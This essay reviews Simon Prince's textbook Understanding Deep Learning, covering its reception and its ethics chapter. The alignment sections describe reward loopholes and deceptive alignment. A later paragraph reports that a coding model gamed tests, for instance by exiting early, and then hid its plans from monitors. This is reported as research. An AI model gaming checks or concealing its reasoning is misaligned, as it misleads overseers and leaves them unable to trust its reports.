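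The best results on most tasks have come from networks with tens or hundreds of layers. Several layers are useful for images because a network can process small patches first and then combine them into larger regions, which is hard to do in one step. Moderately deep networks are also easier to train than shallow ones and seem to do better on new data, but neither effect is well understood, so it is difficult to say how much of the benefit comes from depth itself.

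Prince was less cautious about language models. He wrote in the introduction that such a model "only knows about the statistics of language" and does not understand what its answers mean. Such a firm claim is hard to support if, as he also says, no one really understands how these networks work.

He told RBC Borealis that he hoped the book would become a historical record of how well people understood deep networks in 2023. Some researchers have since grown more optimistic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory is already emerging as a "mechanics" of the learning process. Part of the evidence is a growing number of simplified cases in which mathematics describes the whole course of training. These include deep linear networks, which leave out the clipping step, and cases that use kernels, such as the neural tangent kernel covered in the Borealis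 AI tutorials.

The smallest deep linear network is y = w₁w₂x. Its graph is always a straight line through the origin, but multiplying the two weights changes how the network learns. Suppose the correct slope is 1, both weights start at the same small positive value, and training proceeds in very small steps. With a suitable unit of time, the product *w* = w₁w₂ then grows at the rate 2w(1 − w), which is slow while *w* is tiny. Starting from one millionth, *w* takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. A model with a single weight would learn fastest at the start. Depth alone can therefore produce a long plateau followed by sudden improvement, a pattern that also occurs in real networks.

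There is disagreement about how far such cases go towards answering Prince's questions. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the field with astronomers' early knowledge of the sun. In 2016, researchers knew little more than that deep learning worked well. By 2026 they also had scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training, and some theory of infinitely wide or deep networks. But they had only a very rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems, which is the counterpart of knowing what makes the sun shine. On this view, the joke in Prince's title still holds.

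### Reception and updates

People outside computer science soon began using the book, as Prince had intended. By February 2024, Shiu was teaching physicists from it, with its figures on the slides. Endemann (2024), at the same university, recommended it in *Understanding Deep Learning*, arguing that almost anyone can now build a deep learning model in a few lines of code, while experts stand out by being able to understand, or at least predict, how the model will behave. Skycak, in *The Best Neural Nets Textbook That I've Seen So Far*, praised its illustrations and short numerical examples, and cited its average Amazon rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 112 reviews. These endorsements come from people who liked the book and are little evidence of how much students learn from it compared with other textbooks.

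Its closest rival is *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024) by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop. Prince thanks Christopher Bishop, who also wrote a standard machine learning textbook in 2006, for help and advice. The two books cover much of the same ground, including transformers and diffusion models. Microsoft's page *Deep Learning* describes the Bishops' book as a text for a two-semester course that concentrates on ideas likely to last and includes a self-contained introduction to probability. The Bishops put that introduction near the front, whereas Prince tries to explain background mathematics where a chapter needs it and leaves larger topics to appendices. Unlike the Bishops, he also has chapters on reinforcement learning, the open questions about why deep learning works, and ethics.

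Prince has continued to correct the free PDF, and one version dates from August 2024. Hackaday's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2024) mentioned his request that readers report problems and the separate answer booklet for instructors. The online repository of the book's notebooks was still changing in May 2026, according to its catalogue entry, *udlbook/udlbook* (2026). Prince has said he would like to write a second edition if the first sells enough copies, but there is no sign of one yet.

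## What the book says about the risks of AI

Prince told RBC Borealis that writing about ethics for *Understanding Deep Learning* intimidated him and that he doubted he would be as competent at it as at the scientific parts. His editor at MIT Press encouraged him to expand on the subject, so he worked on the last chapter, chapter 21, "Deep learning and ethics", with Travis LaCroix, a philosopher then at Dalhousie University in Canada. "Essentially, he wrote the chapter", Prince said. Prince's job was to make it accessible to engineers and fit it to the rest of the book. The chapter's arguments are therefore mostly LaCroix's, though Prince put his name to them. The best source for Prince's views in his own words is section 1.4 of the introduction, about two pages long, for which he credits no co-author.

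### What Prince wrote alone

Prince begins section 1.4 by saying that it would be irresponsible to write the book without discussing ethics. He expects AI to change the world at least as much as electricity or the internet did, and thinks its potential for harm is as great as its potential benefits. He lists five concerns: bias, the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions, weapons, concentrated power and existential risk. He returns to the first two at length in chapter 21.

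Prince is fatalistic about the military use of AI and does not propose a ban or a treaty. He writes that all significant technologies have been used in war, directly or indirectly, and that violent conflict seems to be an inevitable feature of human behaviour. He calls AI "arguably the most powerful technology ever built" and has no doubt that armed forces will use it extensively, as they had already begun to do.

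Prince writes that the largest companies are investing in AI for enormous profits, not out of benevolence. He says the technology is likely to concentrate power in the few organisations that control it, and that automation will hit lower-paid, less skilled workers hardest. Optimists reply that the industrial revolution caused similar disruption and led to shorter working hours. Prince answers that no one knows what large-scale use of AI will do to society.

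Prince begins his paragraph on existential risk by claiming that the major threats to the human race all result from technology. His examples are climate change, nuclear weapons, and pandemics that spread faster through a denser and more connected population. He advises great caution about building systems "more capable and extensible than human beings". At best, he writes, such a system would put vast power in the hands of its owners, a danger he has just warned about. At worst, people "will be unable to control it or even understand its motives". He gives no probability, date or account of how people might lose control, and refers readers to the physicist Max Tegmark for more. A few pages earlier, he wrote that language models do not understand their own answers. This is compatible with his warning, which concerns future systems, but he does not explain what would have to change between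 current models and those systems.

Prince writes that capitalism primarily drives the development of AI and that the law is likely to lag well behind. He urges students to lobby their professors if their courses leave out ethics. He also urges people who work on AI in companies to scrutinise their employer's values and help change them, or leave. He told RBC Borealis that he had never felt compromised while working there and that many other companies were less scrupulous.

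He also discussed these subjects in two interviews when the book came out. The Paper Club Podcast episode *Understanding Deep Learning with Simon Prince* (2023) covers AI ethics and engineers' responsibilities. *This is why Deep Learning is really weird* (2023), a long video interview with Tim Scarfe, ends with a segment on ethics. A web search turns up no public statement by Prince on AI risk or policy from 2024 to 2026, though he may have made some in lectures or on social media. The August 2024 version of the free PDF still contains section 1.4.

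### Value alignment

Chapter 21 starts with value alignment, which means making the objectives of an AI system match those of people. LaCroix and Prince identify three difficulties: defining human values completely and correctly, turning them into an objective for a model, and making sure that the model learns to pursue that objective.

The loss function that a model minimises in training is only a proxy for what its designers want. Any mismatch between the two is an outer alignment problem, and it leaves loopholes. LaCroix and Prince give the example of a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so may draw many games instead of winning them. If the rewards are the usual piece values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, the opponent starts with pieces worth 39 points, not counting the king. An agent that exchanges pieces until only the two kings are left earns all 39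 points for a draw, while one that takes a rook and a knight and then gives checkmate earns only 8.

LaCroix and Prince define inner alignment as ensuring that a system's behaviour does not diverge from the intended objective even when the loss function is well specified. They say it can fail if the training algorithm does not find the lowest possible loss or if the training data is unrepresentative.

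The two terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), where inner alignment has a narrower meaning. The paper is about trained networks that are themselves optimisers, which it calls mesa-optimisers. Such a network searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between this internal objective and the one used in training. Many networks have no internal objective. Image classifiers, for instance, are generally not optimisers, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without being an optimiser.

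If a classifier recognised cows by the grass around them, because every cow in its training photographs stood in a field, LaCroix and Prince would call this a failure of inner alignment, while Hubinger and colleagues would call it only a failure to generalise. Hubinger and colleagues' own example of an inner alignment failure is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, an agent that looks for red things does as well as one that looks for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The training data in this example are unrepresentative, which is one of the causes that LaCroix and Prince name.

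What Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment can occur without either of the two causes in the textbook. The network has learned what the training objective is and pursues it only as a means to some other end. It could achieve the lowest possible loss on varied data and still behave differently later. The broader definition is simpler for newcomers, but readers who know only those two causes might conclude that better data and more thorough training would always solve the problem.

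LaCroix and Prince also compare value alignment to the principal–agent problem in economics, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act in its interests. For example, a homeowner wants the highest price, but an estate agent on a 1.5 percent commission gains only £150 from holding out for another £10,000. With AI, they write, such conflicts can arise because someone has misstated the objective or because the system has information that the user lacks. Unlike an estate agent, who has interests before being hired, a network gets its objectives, if it has any, from training.

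Transparency would reduce the gap in information. LaCroix and Prince distinguish between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing how the program carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 but not the code, the learned parameters or the training data. For GPT-4, it did not publish the design either. Even complete transparency would not explain a decision, because no one can understand billions of parameters by looking at them.

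Researchers can sometimes explain individual decisions instead. A method called LIME feeds the network many slightly altered versions of an input, gives the most weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. For a rejected loan application, the simple model might show that a higher income would have changed the outcome. The explanation holds only for applications similar to that one.

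LaCroix and Prince write that Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation suggests a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached", and add in a footnote that this is debatable. The quoted words come from Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

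### Misuse, carbon and copyright

AI can also do harm when it works as intended. LaCroix and Prince write that face recognition has an especially high risk of misuse because authoritarian states can use it to identify and silence protesters. They add that some researchers and policymakers question whether it should exist. LaCroix and Prince do not mention that Prince spent years on methods for recognising people who did not know a camera was there. They also write that making a system more transparent may make it easier for criminals to exploit.

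The chapter overstates the emissions from a single training run of a transformer by a factor of more than 3,000. LaCroix and Prince write that, according to Emma Strubell and her colleagues, training a transformer with 213 million parameters emitted around 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In their 2019 paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum ran several language models for up to a day each and measured the power that the processors drew. They multiplied this by the full training times that the models' developers had reported, and allowed for data centre overheads and the average emissions of US electricity. They estimated that one training run of the transformer emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide. The 284 tonnes was their estimate for an automated search at Google that tried thousands of designs to find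 a better transformer.

The estimate for the search was also too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's own records to estimate 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell and colleagues had assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google used, and had not known that the search mostly trained small models. Much larger models can still have high emissions, and Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

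LaCroix and Prince left open whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and US courts have given only partial answers. Two California judges sided with AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said that such copying will often be illegal, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI. Authors' and news publishers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026). Loopholes in objectives have also become a practical problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen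 Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model OpenAI was training to write code learned to pass tests without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before all the tests had run. When they penalised the model for planning such tricks in its written reasoning, it learned to hide its plans and often went on cheating.

### The "gaydar" study and value-free science

LaCroix and Prince disagree with the many people who regard machine learning as objective because algorithms are just mathematics. They describe four stages of research at which values can enter: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the results. Hardly anyone denies that values affect the first and last stages. Under the value-free ideal of science, however, researchers should keep moral and political values out of the middle two.

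The chapter's case study is a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski that the press nicknamed "gaydar AI". Wang and Kosinski used photographs from a US dating site to train a model to predict whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs of a gay man and five of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 91 percent of the time. News headlines misreported this as 91 percent accuracy for any one person. But in Wang and Kosinski's simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay were gay.

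LaCroix and Prince criticize every stage of Wang and Kosinski's study. Its most obvious use is to persecute people in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and it does nothing to benefit gay people. Its photographs showed mostly white people, and taking pictures and sexual orientation from a dating site raises privacy questions. Wang and Kosinski attributed the result to facial structure, but the model seems to have used grooming, presentation and lifestyle. LaCroix and Prince also reject the claim in the paper's title that deep networks can detect sexual orientation from faces, writing, "They cannot".

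That is too strong, because dating photographs evidently carry some information about sexual orientation. John Leuner's 2019 replication, which they cite elsewhere in the chapter, used new photographs from dating sites and predicted orientation correctly for 68 percent of men and 77 percent of women. With heavily blurred faces the figures were still 63 and 72 percent, so much of the information may lie in the colours and brightness of the picture. Wang and Kosinski had presented their paper as a warning about privacy, and a government could use such a model to persecute gay people whether the model relied on bone structure or hairstyles.

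A defender of value-free science could also reply that many of these faults are simply bad science. An unrepresentative sample is a mistake by anyone's standards. To show that careful work involves values too, LaCroix and Prince use an argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one generalises from examples:

1. Training examples cover only a tiny proportion of the possible inputs, so a model's prediction for a new input can always be wrong, however much data it has learned from.
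2. Accepting a prediction therefore risks one kind of mistake, and rejecting it risks another.
3. To choose between them, someone has to judge which mistake would be worse.
4. This is a value judgment, so no one can use the model without making one.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 percent chance of having a disease. If failing to treat a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, treatment makes sense whenever the probability is above 10 percent. If the treatment is so dangerous that treating a healthy patient is nine times as bad as failing to treat a sick one, the threshold is 90 percent. The same prediction therefore leads to treatment in the first case but not in the second, and the data can't determine which decision is right.

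The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956, arguing that a scientist can report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Prince's own face recognition models did something similar, since they calculated the probability of a match and left the user to decide how much certainty to require. But Richard Rudner, whom Jeffrey was answering, had already pointed out that a scientist who settles on a figure of 40 percent is accepting a claim that might be wrong. Developers face the same difficulty when they decide that a model's probabilities are reliable enough for doctors to use.

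Rudner's reply is convincing for models that people rely on. It gives less support to LaCroix and Prince's conclusion that machine learning models are "deeply value-laden", because the stakes vary so much between models. An error in a model that sorts holiday photographs matters little by almost anyone's values.

### Who should act

LaCroix and Prince call responsible AI research a collective action problem, because the best outcomes depend on cooperation but cooperating may not be in any individual's interest. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both test their models carefully and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

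LaCroix and Prince recommend that researchers communicate responsibly, without overstating what their systems can do or describing them in misleadingly human terms, and that they encourage diversity, so that technology does not reflect only the perspective of the people who now build it. Both steps may be worthwhile, but neither changes the incentives in the example. A fine of 2 for rushing would change them, because careful testing would then have the higher payoff whatever the other company did. LaCroix and Prince say little about such rules, even though they doubt at the start of the chapter that voluntary ethics guidelines are effective. The closest the chapter comes to existential risk is an exercise in which readers discuss the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

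LaCroix and Prince close with four points:

- Research in machine learning cannot avoid ethics, because even theoretical work may affect society and industry pays for much academic research.
- Even purely technical decisions can involve values.
- Researchers should question the social and political structures in which AI work takes place, and not just whether a particular system is fair.
- Social and ethical problems don't necessarily require technical solutions, so scientists who want to bring about positive change must take a political and moral position.

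The last point is the most open to objection, because LaCroix and Prince also write that "one community's good is another's harm". Researchers have no special authority on moral questions, and no one elected them. If they build their own politics into systems that millions of people use, those who disagree have good reason to distrust both the systems and the research. Researchers might do better to state which value judgments a system requires and leave the decisions to bodies that answer to the public. LaCroix and Prince suggest working with the communities that a technology is most likely to affect. This could work well for a system in a single hospital, but it would be harder for a widely used chatbot, which affects people who disagree on many moral questions.

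Some of the risks do call for technical solutions. Prince warns in the introduction that people might lose control of AI. Political decisions could slow its development or forbid certain systems, but anyone who still built a system more capable than people would need a technical way to control it.
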